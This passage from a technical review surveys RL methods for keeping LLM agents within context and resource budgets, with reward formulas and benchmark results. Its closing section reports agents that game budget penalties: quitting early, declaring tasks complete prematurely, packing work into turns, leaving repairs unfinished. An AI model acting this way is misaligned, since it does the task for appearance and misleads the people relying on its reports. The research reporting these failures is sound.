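If $R_i$ is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and $Q_{i,t}$ is the penalty on token *t* of rollout *i*, the advantage of that token is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{\operatorname{clip}(R_i + Q_{i,t},\, 0,\, 1) - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

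Clipping keeps the adjusted reward between 0 and 1, so the penalties only affect successful rollouts, because a failed rollout's reward is already 0. The mean includes only task rewards, so a penalty on one rollout doesn't raise the advantages of the others. The table shows the results for groups of eight.

| Tokens | 3 of 8 rollouts succeed | 7 of 8 rollouts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rollout, no penalty | +1.29 | +0.38 |
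| Successful rollout, branch that strayed (−0.2) | +0.88 | −0.23 |
| Successful rollout, overlong main thread or failed call (−1) | −0.77 | −2.65 |
| Failed rollout | −0.77 | −2.65 |

A penalty of −1 treats the affected tokens as if the whole rollout had failed. With the smaller penalty, a straying branch still has a positive advantage unless the agent solves the task more than 80% of the time.

The penalty for an overlong main thread starts well before the context overflows, so the agent can learn from rollouts that it still completes. But the penalty is crude because it applies to the whole thread. If the agent makes a sensible plan in its second turn and a long test log later triggers the penalty, training can make the agent less likely to plan that way again. The penalty also penalizes the agent's messages, although tool replies usually take up most of the space.

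Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model with and without the penalties. BrowseComp-Plus contains research questions, and SWE-bench Verified contains real bug reports. The last two columns show how often the agent finished within its context limit.

| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified | Finished, BrowseComp-Plus | Finished, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches, before reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 49.2% | 80.6% | 78.1% |
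| Branches, GRPO | 56.7% | 56.4% | 73.8% | 61.2% |
| Branches, GRPO with penalties | 62.0% | 58.0% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| Single 32K context, GRPO | 44.6% | 48.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Single 327K context, GRPO | 54.0% | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Summaries at 32K, GRPO | 52.7% | 55.0% | not reported | not reported |

Plain GRPO made the agent more accurate but less likely to finish. With the penalties, it finished far more often, and its main thread on BrowseComp-Plus averaged 7,752 tokens instead of 22,285. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalties changed how the agent managed its context.

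The three penalties had a smaller effect on accuracy, adding eight correct answers out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus and eight repaired bugs out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified. On BrowseComp-Plus, the branches made more difference, since plain GRPO reached 56.7% with them and 44.6% in a single context of the same size. Sun and colleagues did not remove the penalties one at a time, so it is unknown which of them mattered.

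Despite the smaller context, the penalties raised the average number of tool calls compared with plain GRPO, from 16.0 to 19.2 on BrowseComp-Plus and from 79.5 to 96.5 on SWE-bench Verified. On the hardest research questions, the agent's responses grew from about 100K to over 160K tokens during training.

### TreeFlex: a forced save when the context is full

*TreeFlex* replaces the penalty for a long main thread with a rule in the harness. The agent saves its progress at intervals with a short summary. It then looks over the summaries, chooses a saved state to resume, possibly an old one, and writes itself an instruction for the next stretch of work. If that work fills the context, the harness requires the agent to save and choose again.

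The team kept the penalty of −1 for failed tool calls and, on research questions, the penalty of −0.2 for work outside the instruction. As in Context-Folding, both apply only to successful rollouts. The −0.2 penalty now applies to the turn with the irrelevant search instead of to a whole branch.

When every rollout in a group succeeds, the standard deviation of the task rewards is zero, and the Context-Folding formula as written divides by it. *TreeFlex* divides by 1 instead, so a penalty of −0.2 gives an advantage of −0.2.

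With a 4-billion-parameter model and a 32K context limit, *TreeFlex* answered 48.8% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with 42.8% for the Context-Folding agent and 41.5% for an agent with a single context. Raising the single-context agent's limit to 254K increased its score only to 42.7%. Sun and colleagues had seen a larger gain, about 9 percentage points, with a model nine times the size. Smaller models may be less able to use the extra context.

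On SWE-bench Verified, a 9-billion-parameter model resolved 54.9% of the tasks with *TreeFlex* and 43.3% with Context-Folding. It took 113 turns and 29 minutes per task with *TreeFlex*, compared with 49 turns and 6 minutes with Context-Folding.

Part of that gap arose because the smaller model hardly used the branches. Before training, it opened one in only 2 of 1,500 rollouts, and 96% of the rollouts ended at the context limit. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the agent sometimes tries, so exempting branch-opening turns from the penalty could do little to encourage them here. After training, 17% of the rollouts ended with the agent declaring that it had finished, up from 4%.

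*TreeFlex* then added a prompt that told the agent to delegate its work in small steps, which raised the share of resolved tasks to 49.5% without any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with this prompt lowered the share to 45.2%, and how the agent's rollouts ended explains the drop.

| Rollouts with the new prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Finished and resolved the task | 31.5% | 40.8% |
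| Resolved the task without finishing | 18.1% | 4.4% |

In training, this agent earned a reward only if it declared that it had finished. The test used forced submission and graded the final repository whether or not the agent had declared this. The agent had learned to finish, but it left fewer working repairs in the rollouts it didn't finish. The trained agent is 9 percentage points better for a user who needs a completed submission, but 4 points worse for one whose harness collects whatever work exists.

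### Deleting old tool replies

A simpler way to make room is to delete old tool replies. Tang, Xiang and colleagues let up to five accumulate, then replace the older ones with a note to rerun the tool if necessary, while keeping the agent's own reasoning. They argue that a reply mostly affects the agent's next decision and has little influence on much later ones.

They first tested this on gpt-oss-120b without any training, using BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions:

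| Method | 32K context | 64K context | 128K context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 9.0% | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Summaries by a separate model | 10.0% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| Delete old tool replies | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Deletion more than tripled accuracy at 32K but added only 3 points at 128K, where the full history fitted much more often. Accuracy with deletion didn't change with context size because the agent could take nearly 100 turns within 32K, so the limit that mattered was the 100-turn maximum.

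The team also trained a 32-billion-parameter agent this way, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no penalty for overflow. Its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 21.2% to 33.5%. Deleting old replies makes training more work, because the model has to learn from each message in the context it had when it wrote that message. Each rollout therefore has to be split at each deletion. By the team's formula, a rollout with 60 tool calls becomes 19 training sequences.

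Deletion can also remove evidence that the agent still needs. *LexiHorizon*, which likewise keeps the last five tool replies, checked for this in its search agent and found 55 rollouts in which a deleted reply had contained evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the agent had already written the evidence into its reasoning. It lost the evidence in the other 11, all of which had more than 40 tool calls. Long searches need deletion most, but at that length the agent lost the evidence about a third of the time.

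The agent trained with deletion made 54.9 tool calls on average, compared with 29.5 for one trained without it. Its final context was still much smaller, at about 19,000 tokens instead of 51,000. The team also trained a version with deletion but half the context:

| Training | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Gave a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128K, old replies deleted | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% | 99.9% |
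| 128K, everything kept | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% | 96.0% |
| 64K, old replies deleted | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 67.0% |

During training with a 64K-token limit, rollouts kept hitting the limit. The agent's responses became much shorter, it used its tools less, and the reward fell to almost nothing. The team attributes this to truncation stopping too many rollouts before they could earn a reward. This is plausible, but the size of the collapse is puzzling. In tests of the 128K agent, 95% of the final contexts were shorter than about 28,000 tokens, so 64K should have been enough. Contexts may have been longer early in training, or the limit may also have counted deleted text.

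### Starting the search again

Deleting tool replies doesn't help when the agent's own reasoning fills the context, which can happen when the agent keeps rephrasing a hopeless query. *LexiHorizon* therefore has the harness delete everything except the instructions and the question once the agent has written 32,768 tokens without giving an answer. The agent then starts over, up to three times per rollout.

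Resets raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on BrowseComp-ZH, lowered it by 2.3 on XBench and left it unchanged on WebWalkerQA. An agent trained with resets also wrote fewer extremely long responses, even when tested without resets.

That result is a little surprising, because training ignores the deleted attempts, including any looping that led to the reset. The developer still pays to generate the deleted text, which can exceed 98,000 tokens in a rollout with three resets. The agent also keeps no record of what it tried, so it can repeat a mistake.

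### Letting the agent write summaries

A summary can keep the main findings while removing the text around them. In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent to write summaries that replace its earlier history. If a summary omits an important fact, the agent has to continue without it. Training changes how the agent writes summaries, which changes the contexts in which it has to act. Shao and colleagues argue that this can cause a spiral in which poor summaries lead to failures and training on those failures makes the summaries worse.

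Summaries are scored separately from other actions. The agent receives +0.2 for a summary if it used the summary and solved the task, and −0.2 if there was no information to summarize. The bonus measures quality only loosely, since the agent also receives it for a poor summary whenever it succeeds anyway.

A further term in the training objective encourages the agent to act as it would have with the full history. Its main benefit was that it kept training stable. Without it, the agent began to produce large amounts of repetitive text after about 50 steps, and training collapsed at step 173. On two sets of factual questions, the term raised one score from 34.9 to 38.5 and lowered the other from 33.3 to 32.9.

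Summaries kept the context short while the agent worked, but much of that benefit was lost in training, because comparing the two contexts requires the model to process the full history. Each training step took about 934 seconds with the comparison term and 98 without it, and peak memory rose from 85 to 406 gigabytes.

In *ECHO*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found another drawback when they trained a search agent with SUPO, an earlier method that repeatedly condenses the history into one summary. The agent could work for longer, but it took more turns, wrote longer responses and needed more time to generate them. Once the history is a single summary, useful facts can't be traced to the searches that produced them during training, so a correct answer also rewards redundant searches.

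*ECHO* instead has the agent write a short note after every turn. When the context fills up, the agent selects the notes it needs, and the harness combines them with the latest turns. The other notes remain available. This agent answered 43.4% of held-out BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with 36.1% for SUPO and 28.9% for plain GRPO, and it took fewer turns than the SUPO agent.

Xie and colleagues also changed the learning rule, so the notes alone may not explain the improvement. They use only positive advantages and apply them to just three things: the last part of a rollout, the turns whose notes the agent selected, and the writing and selection of those notes. A rollout counts as too long only if the selected notes and recent turns still don't fit in the context. Because the rule uses only positive advantages, a low score for such a rollout can't directly discourage anything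 the agent did.

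## Do agents learn to keep within a stated limit?

Training can make agents keep within a limit much more often, if they know the limit and their reward depends on it. In the most direct comparison, by Lamb and colleagues, the better rewards raised both compliance and success within budget, but no agent complied every time. Showing an untrained agent how much budget it has left can also help, although the experiments don't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the advice that came with it.

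### Why an agent needs to know the time left

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), which predates language-model agents, pointed out that the best action near a deadline depends on the time remaining, but many standard training environments did not show the agent that time. Two situations that differ only in the time left then look identical to the agent, and training averages their outcomes.

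One of their examples is a game with a fixed number of steps, say ten. The agent starts in a safe place where waiting earns nothing. It can jump once, which earns 1 point, but it then loses 1 point on every remaining step. Jumping on the last step scores 1, one step earlier scores 0, and on the first step scores −8. An agent that knows the time left can wait for nine steps and jump on the tenth, while one that can't tell the steps apart does best by never jumping.

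In a second example, a car is queuing nine places from an exit, and the agent earns 1 point for getting there. At each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward 50% of the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. When the car has one place to go, overtaking is better if only one step is left. If there is plenty of time, staying in the queue is almost certain to succeed, while repeated overtaking would succeed only about 89% of the time. An agent that was told the remaining time learned to take more risks as it ran out. Without that information, the agent could only learn a fixed mix of safe and risky moves for each position.

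A language-model agent can count its past turns, and Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough information if the limit never changes.

Knowing the deadline can also teach an agent habits that suit only that deadline. A simulated hopping robot learned to gain distance by throwing itself forward just before time ran out, though it would then have fallen over. This is sensible if the task ends there, but harmful if the developer set the limit only to save training time. For that case, Pardo and colleagues add an estimate of the reward the agent would have received by continuing. With this correction, a robot trained on episodes of 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps. GRPO doesn't estimate future rewards, so a developer who trains with 60 turns and deploys with 150 can't apply the correction directly.

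### How Lamb and colleagues compared the rewards

Lamb and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments use AppWorld, where the agent carries out everyday digital requests by writing Python code that calls simulated apps. They set three kinds of budget there:

- steps, where each block of code the agent sends counts as one
- API calls, including calls that only look up documentation
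- tokens the agent writes, including its reasoning but not the replies it receives

The fourth kind of budget limits turns in BabyAI, a gridworld that the agent sees as text. The four kinds of budget and two model sizes give eight settings, and a separate agent is trained for each reward in each setting. Each agent therefore handles many budget values but only one resource.

The prompt states the total budget, and the harness reports the remaining budget after every turn. If the agent exceeds the budget, the message shows zero remaining and the size of the overrun. The 9-billion-parameter model was trained with six step budgets, ranging from 10 to 29. Most rollouts could continue past their budget, up to 40 turns for that model on AppWorld, so the harness could record overruns instead of preventing them.

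The team compared ten budget-dependent rewards with the untrained models and with agents trained on task reward alone. The task-reward agents saw the same budget messages but were not penalized for exceeding the budget. Within each setting, all the rewards used the same training method, prompts, budgets and random seed, though one also required the harness to stop training rollouts at the budget.

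The two main measures are success within budget and compliance. If *C* is the amount a rollout uses when nothing stops it at the budget *b*, then

$$\text{success within budget} = P(\text{solved and } C \le b), \qquad \text{compliance} = P(C \le b)$$

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts with a budget of 20 turns. Within the budget, it solves 50 tasks and fails 20. After exceeding the budget, it solves 20 and fails 10. Its success rate within budget is 50% and its compliance rate is 70%. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, an agent that gave up immediately would have perfect compliance but solve no tasks.

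### Budget messages without a budget reward

The untrained models did poorly even though they could see their budgets. With 36 steps, the larger one solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. The harness stopped the larger model at turn 40, so the 36-step budget can't explain most of its failures, and many must reflect difficulty with the tasks themselves. Its results with token budgets are better evidence of how well it keeps to a limit, and it stayed within those budgets in fewer than half of its attempts.

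Training on task reward alone made the agents more successful, but they still complied poorly with the limit. The stronger budget-dependent rewards improved both success and compliance, although some of the weaker ones did no better than task reward alone in certain settings. The differences in success often shrank when budgets were generous, as expected when few attempts come near the limit.

Agents trained with budget-dependent rewards generally used more steps or tokens when the budget was larger, partly by changing how much work they did in each step. Agents trained on task reward alone used similar amounts whatever the budget. The test rollouts could run past the budget, so for a given agent and set of tasks, only the budget messages changed from one budget to another. This is good evidence that the agents trained with budget-dependent rewards responded to the stated number rather than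 just learning to finish quickly. The evidence is weaker for API calls, which rose sharply with task difficulty but changed little with the budget.

Staying within budget also has a cost. When Lamb and colleagues counted late successes too, agents that used more resources generally solved more tasks.

### Which rewards worked best

To rank the rewards, the team found the best result at each budget and measured how far each reward fell short of it. They averaged these gaps over the budgets in a setting and then over the eight settings. Because every reward is compared with the same best results, the difference between two rewards' mean gaps equals their average difference in success within budget.

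The middle columns of the table give the score for a solved task, worked out from the formulas.

| Reward | Success exactly at the limit | Success 25% over | Mean gap to the best result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual: mild graded penalty and learned price | 1 | 0.375 to 0.875 | 2.92 |
| Every overrun scores 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Steady charge from the first action | 0.5 | 0.375 | 3.75 |
| Steeper graded penalty | 1 | 0.76 | 3.82 |
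| S-shaped charge from the first action | 0.5 | 0.38 | 4.31 |
| Success loses value exponentially after the limit | 1 | 0.61 | 4.32 |
| Every overrun scores −1 | 1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate: learned price alone | 1 | 0 to 1 | 7.46 |
| Rollout stops at the limit | 1 | not possible | 7.56 |
| Mild graded penalty alone | 1 | 0.875 | 14.01 |

No reward was best everywhere. The steeper graded penalty came first most often, but only at about 20% of budgets.

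Scoring overruns −1 generally gave the highest compliance of any reward, but it lowered success within budget by an average of 2.67 points compared with scoring them 0. This fits the earlier calculation in which a larger penalty makes an agent submit doubtful work sooner. The −1 reward was still the best of the ten rewards at 16% of budgets, while the zero reward was best at 12%, so the −1 reward must have done considerably worse at other budgets. If the harness will stop the deployed agent at the limit anyway, the lost successes matter more than the extra compliance.

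If every overrun scores 0, an agent that exceeds the limit earns no reward whether the harness stops it there or lets it continue. Yet letting the agent continue during training gave 4.23 points more success within budget than stopping it at the limit. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to the additional turns. When the agent continues and another rollout in the group succeeds in time, training discourages what the agent did after the limit as well as before it.

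That would readily explain better compliance. But success within budget depends only on what happens before the limit, so what the agent learns from the late turns must somehow carry over to earlier ones. It isn't learning from late solutions, because these score 0 too. The comparison also doesn't account for the compute used by the additional turns. An attempt with a budget of 10 steps can run to turn 40, up to four times as many turns, and the team trained both versions for the same number of updates. With equal compute, the version that stops at the limit could have had more updates.

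Used alone, the mild graded penalty adapted from *DAPO* gave by far the worst result, 11.09 points behind Dual, which adds a second penalty that training adjusts for each budget. The gap may have arisen because the graded penalty was too small, rather than because Dual's added penalty was learned. An agent that solves a task in 25 turns on a 20-turn budget still receives a reward of 0.875. With a budget of 29 and a maximum of 40 turns, the largest possible penalty is only 0.19.

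The steeper graded penalty supports this reading. If *R* is the task reward, it gives

$$R - \tanh\bigl(\max(0,\; C/b - 1)\bigr)$$

For small overruns, this penalty subtracts about twice as much as the mild version. It has no learned penalty weight, yet its gap was 3.82, less than a point worse than Dual's.

The learned penalty didn't do well alone either, and the likeliest cause seems to be its slow start. It begins at zero, and at a budget the agent exceeds 10% of the time, it could reach at most about 0.36 in the larger model's 120 updates, so a late success would keep most of its value throughout training. Dual's graded penalty applies from the first update and may compensate for this, but the team didn't test it with a fixed penalty in place of the learned one. The learned penalty also has no effect in a group where every rollout overruns, but this seems a less likely cause, because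 giving all overruns 0 has the same weakness and that reward had less than half the gap.

### New budgets, harder tasks and another benchmark

On AppWorld, the trained agents also handled budgets they had not seen in training. The step and API-call tests included new budgets both inside and outside the training range. The token tests included only new budgets inside that range, and the BabyAI tests reused the training budgets.

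Lamb and colleagues then tested the step-budget agents on a harder set of 417 AppWorld tasks, some of which use unfamiliar apps. Agents trained with the stronger budget rewards generally still did better than both the untrained models and agents trained on task reward alone. The larger model's success continued to rise with budgets beyond 29 steps, the highest in training, which suggests that it hadn't merely learned to finish by a certain turn.

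The test least like the training tasks was ASTRA, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars, messages and contacts. The agents attempted 3,116 scenarios without further training, with budgets of 2 to 14 steps, mostly below the training minimum of 10. Success rose with the budget and then levelled off, and the stronger rewards again generally did better than the baselines. Agents trained with a score of −1 for overruns were still among those that most often kept within the budget.

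ASTRA normally has its own format for tool calls, but for this test it was adapted to AppWorld's Python interface and budget instructions. The test therefore shows that the behavior carries over to new tasks and tools. It is still unknown whether the behavior would carry over to a different interface or to a budget on something other than steps.

### How far to trust the rankings

Most of these results come from a single training run per reward and setting. The team repeated two of the rewards with two more seeds, using the larger model and step budgets. Success at intermediate budgets differed between seeds by about ten points with the mild graded penalty and by a few points with the steeper one. The steeper penalty still did better overall, although the two were close at loose budgets.

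Averaging over eight settings reduces this noise, so the 11-point difference between the mild graded penalty and Dual is probably real. The top six rewards lie within 1.4 points of one another, so their order could easily change with new seeds. The smaller differences, such as the 2.67 points between scoring overruns 0 and scoring them −1, are also somewhat uncertain.

The main runs also ended while the agents were still improving. When the team continued the repeated runs from 120 to 200 updates, success rose at many budgets. Some rewards may rank higher partly because agents learn faster with them, so a longer comparison might narrow the gaps.

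All the evidence comes from one family of models in simulated environments. Besides stating the budget, the prompts included an instruction to stay strictly within it, an explanation of what counted towards it and advice on how to save it. Every agent in a setting had the same prompt, so these additions don't bias the comparison of rewards. But Lamb and colleagues never removed the advice or the running count, so we can't tell from their results how much either contributed.

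### What the running count adds

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a running count of tool calls without training the models. They compared the same models with and without Budget Tracker, which adds a short message after each tool reply giving the number of calls used and remaining.

| Tasks and model | Maximum calls | Without the tracker | With the tracker |
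|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |

The largest gain was on real bug reports with a limit of 50 calls. The agent used about 46 calls per task both with and without the tracker. Without it, ten more calls raised the success rate from 36.8% to 53.2%, so many attempts had probably been close to a working submission when they ran out of calls. The tracker gives the agent a chance to submit before it reaches the limit.

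On BrowseComp, by contrast, the plain agent used too little of its budget. It could make up to 100 searches but averaged only about 14 and never used all 100. Liu and colleagues found that it stopped because it treated its answer as adequate or its search as stuck. With the tracker, accuracy kept rising as the budget grew.

The customer-service result is harder to attribute to the count. The plain agent used fewer than 7 of its 50 calls, so the limit hardly mattered, yet the tracker raised success by 4 points. Some of this improvement may come from the tracker's other text. It begins with advice on using tools at different budget levels, and each later message includes an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. Testing a version with the advice but no numbers would help settle this.

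Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature that already gives deployed Claude models a running countdown of tokens for a whole agentic task. The budget is advisory and, unlike the token budgets on AppWorld, includes tool results as well as the model's own output.

For agents in training, the closest evidence on what a count can and can't do comes from BudgetMix. Zhu and colleagues showed the turns remaining both to these agents and to agents trained only with the full number of turns. The training settings were otherwise identical, so the spread of budgets was the only difference. Averaged over four kinds of task, two model sizes and three training methods, the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight tries changed as follows:

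| Turns allowed in the test | Gain from varied training budgets |
|---|---|
| 25% of the full allowance | +7.5 points |
| 50% | +5.3 points |
| 75% | +4.0 points |
| 100% | +1.3 points |

A count of the turns remaining therefore isn't enough to prepare an agent for a tight budget if it has trained only with a generous one, because during that training the count adds little information to the number of turns already used. But these tests stopped every agent at the limit, so they don't measure whether an agent would stay within it without being stopped. An agent that had just learned to work faster at every budget could have shown a similar pattern.

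The count may not need to appear every turn, since the search agent in *One Policy, Any Budget* did well without one after the early part of training.

### Answering when the limit arrives

An agent can also learn what to do when the harness blocks further tool calls. In *AdaTurn*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that examines parts of an image before answering a question. The prompt states the maximum number of turns, which varies during training. If the agent requests another tool call on its last turn, the harness discards the request, tells it that the budget is exhausted and requires an answer. The reward then depends on the answer's accuracy and format, as in any other attempt.

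One agent was trained with forced answers and a stated turn budget that varied. With four turns on a visual search test, it answered 47.6% of the medium-difficulty questions and 39.0% of the hard ones correctly. Mini-o3, whose training masks overruns, scored 36.7% and 26.5%. With 32 turns, the two agents were almost equal. Mini-o3 often gave no answer when it had only four turns, so part of the gain comes from replacing a missing answer with an informed guess. This comparison can't separate the effect of forcing answers from that of stating and varying the budget.

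This is useful when a partial search can still support an answer, but it teaches the agent less about keeping to the limit. The agent has no incentive to stop by itself, as with full credit for a forced submission, and its accuracy doesn't show whether it would stop without the harness.

### Estimating how much work remains

To make good use of an accurate count of what it has left, an agent must also judge how much more the task needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that judgment in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. They recorded attempts made without a budget, then replayed each one turn by turn. At each turn, they told the model how much it had used so far and asked it either to give a range for how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible.

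All five models were too optimistic in all four environments, underestimating how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. They were also slow to recognize failure. In attempts that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Success at the task only weakly predicted accuracy in estimation. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 71.9%, but in its successful attempts its estimated range contained the true amount only 30.3% of the time.

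The estimates were still good enough to reduce wasted computation. Stopping whenever a model labeled a task impossible cut token use on failed attempts by 28% to 64% and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training improved models' predictions of whether they could finish more than their estimates of cost. After fine-tuning on examples, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its cost ranges contained the true value at most 47% of the time, even after reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues tested models' predictions about a recorded attempt, which may not match how the models act during one. An agent could learn to submit in time without being able to give a good estimate.

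Budgets in seconds add another difficulty because the agent can't tell from its text how long a tool took to run. In Ma, Li and colleagues' *Timely Machine* (2026), models had to solve reasoning problems in three quarters of their usual time and could call a timer. These problems normally need a single answer, so the timer was the only tool.

| Problems | Qwen3-8B finished on time | Time-trained 8B model finished on time | Qwen3-8B used the timer |
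|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.0% | 52.0% | 94.0% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 56.0% | 66.0% |

Qwen3-8B often did not use the timer. Even on GPQA-Diamond, where it used the timer in nearly every attempt, it finished late in most of them.

The time-trained model always used the timer. Ma and colleagues trained it first on demonstrations that kept to time limits, then with a reward that gave late answers 0. Correct answers given on time also earned a bonus that grew with the share of the time used, to discourage needless haste. The results reflect both stages, so they don't show how much the reward itself improved punctuality. Even after both stages, the model missed the deadline on almost half of the problems.

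## How do agents avoid the penalty without doing the task well?

An agent can avoid a penalty for overruns by giving up early, by packing more work into each turn, or by leaving out work that the task needs. Researchers have reported all three. Controlled comparisons link the last two to the reward, although the evidence on leaving out work comes from a model that writes single answers. It is less clear how much the penalty contributes to giving up early. Penalizing the agent for stopping too soon can help, but it also gives the agent a reason to waste the rest of its budget on tasks it can't solve.

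### Stopping before the problem is solved

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter controller to guide a second model, the reasoner, through a mathematics problem. They left the reasoner unchanged. At each step, the controller reads the reasoner's latest paragraph and the percentage of the token budget remaining, then chooses one of seven moves, such as planning, checking or concluding, and writes the opening words of the next paragraph. The controller acts over many turns, but its budget is measured in tokens and the result is a single answer.

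Xia and colleagues argue that a penalty for overspending alone would teach the controller to conclude on problems it hasn't solved. Their reward therefore also penalizes wrong answers that leave budget unused. If *b* is the share of the budget left at the end, which is negative after overspending, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha \min(b,\, 0) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\alpha\,|b| & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

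Neither penalty applies when the controller finishes within 10% of the budget, above or below. The scores for a budget of 10,000 tokens are as follows.

| Tokens used | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 6,000 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 14,000 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

A correct answer is never penalized for coming early, so the controller can still finish easy problems quickly. If the only penalty were for exceeding the limit, the first two wrong answers in the table would score 0.

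If only overspending is penalized, tokens within the budget don't reduce the reward, so a controller that has used a fifth of its budget gains nothing by giving up. Quitting raises its expected reward only if a solution would probably take it over the budget, so the argument for the extra penalty applies only in that case. Suppose the controller would end 40% over, for a penalty of 0.2. It should then continue if its chance of reaching a correct answer is above 20%, and otherwise quit.

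To test the extra penalty, Xia and colleagues trained another controller without it. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter reasoner, and the average number of tokens in brackets. Before reinforcement learning, the controller had learned only from example solutions.

| Token budget | Before reinforcement learning | Penalty for overspending only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
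| 2,499 | 31.3% (3,248) | 31.3% (3,033) | 29.3% (3,366) |
| 4,998 | 38.0% (5,403) | 38.0% (4,549) | 42.7% (5,451) |
| 7,498 | 52.0% (7,238) | 42.7% (5,463) | 51.3% (6,711) |
| 9,997 | 56.7% (8,693) | 46.7% (5,550) | 60.0% (8,200) |
| 12,497 | 59.3% (10,174) | 42.0% (5,814) | 58.0% (10,012) |

When trained without the penalty for unused budget, the controller never averaged more than about 5,800 tokens, even when it could use twice as many. At the three largest budgets, it was 9 to 16 percentage points less accurate than the controller trained with both penalties. It was also less accurate at those budgets than it had been before reinforcement learning.

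The comparison shows that penalizing unused budget prevents early stopping. It doesn't show that the overspending penalty causes early stopping, because Xia and colleagues trained no controller on correctness alone, and such a controller might have stopped early too. On science questions, they found that the reasoners' wrong attempts tended to run much longer than their correct ones when no controller guided them. If the same was true in training, rewarding correct answers would by itself have favored short attempts. The training problems also had reference solutions of at most 8,192 tokens, so the controller may rarely have needed a larger budget.

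Agents can also stop early when the count of their remaining budget is misleading. When Xia and colleagues replaced the percentage with a random number at every turn, the controller used only about 5,000 tokens however large the budget was, and its accuracy levelled off at 34.7%. With no count, it used about 11,000 tokens and reached 53.9%. One likely reason for the early stopping is that a random number soon makes the budget look almost gone.

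Xia and colleagues compared the guided and unguided reasoners problem by problem to see where the token savings came from. Less than 5% of the saved tokens came from attempts where guidance turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With the 7-billion-parameter reasoner, 28% came from attempts where guidance turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Other developers could use the same comparison to check whether shortening attempts makes agents fail tasks they would otherwise solve. These figures are less reassuring than they seem, though, because they come from the smallest budget that preserved the unguided reasoner's accuracy, which leaves out the tighter budgets where early stopping would reduce accuracy most.

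### Declaring the task complete too soon

Attempts can also get shorter as the reward rises, even without a penalty for turns. This happened in *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to navigate simulated phone screens. The agent sees a screenshot and either clicks an icon or declares the task complete. It gets a reward of 1 if it reaches a named page and 0 otherwise.

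In one run, the average length of the agent's output fell sharply early in training while the reward climbed. According to *GUI Exploration Lab*, the agent had learned to declare completion too early instead of learning which icons to click. The paper attributes this to a reward that depends mainly on the final turn and to a choice of only two actions, one of which ends the attempt.

This explanation is incomplete. Under the stated reward, an agent that declares completion on the wrong page earns nothing, so more false declarations shouldn't raise the reward. The reward in the faulty run must have depended at least partly on something other than reaching the page. The paper uses a separate reward of this kind for training on single steps. It gives a point for clicking in the right place, and "complete" earns the same point automatically because it has no location. The paper doesn't say whether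 the faulty run used a similar rule.

The remedy was to keep mostly click actions in training. The output then stayed about the same length, and the reward rose more gradually. This works in a simulator that can detect when the agent has reached the right page. It would suit a coding agent less well, because the agent has to submit its patch, and one that rarely practiced submitting could leave finished fixes unsubmitted, as Song and colleagues' agent did. Coding agents also need this remedy less, since a premature submission fails the tests and scores 0 if the bug is still there.

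### Doing more in each turn

An agent that is short of turns can use each one for more work. Lamb and colleagues measured this in the agents they trained with step budgets on AppWorld, where one step can include several API calls. With a budget of 15 steps, the 9-billion-parameter model made the following number of calls per step:

| Training | API calls per step |
|---|---|
| None | 1.45 |
| Task reward alone | 1.03 |
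| Steeper graded penalty | 1.63 |
| Every overrun scores 0 | 1.73 |
| Dual | 1.76 |

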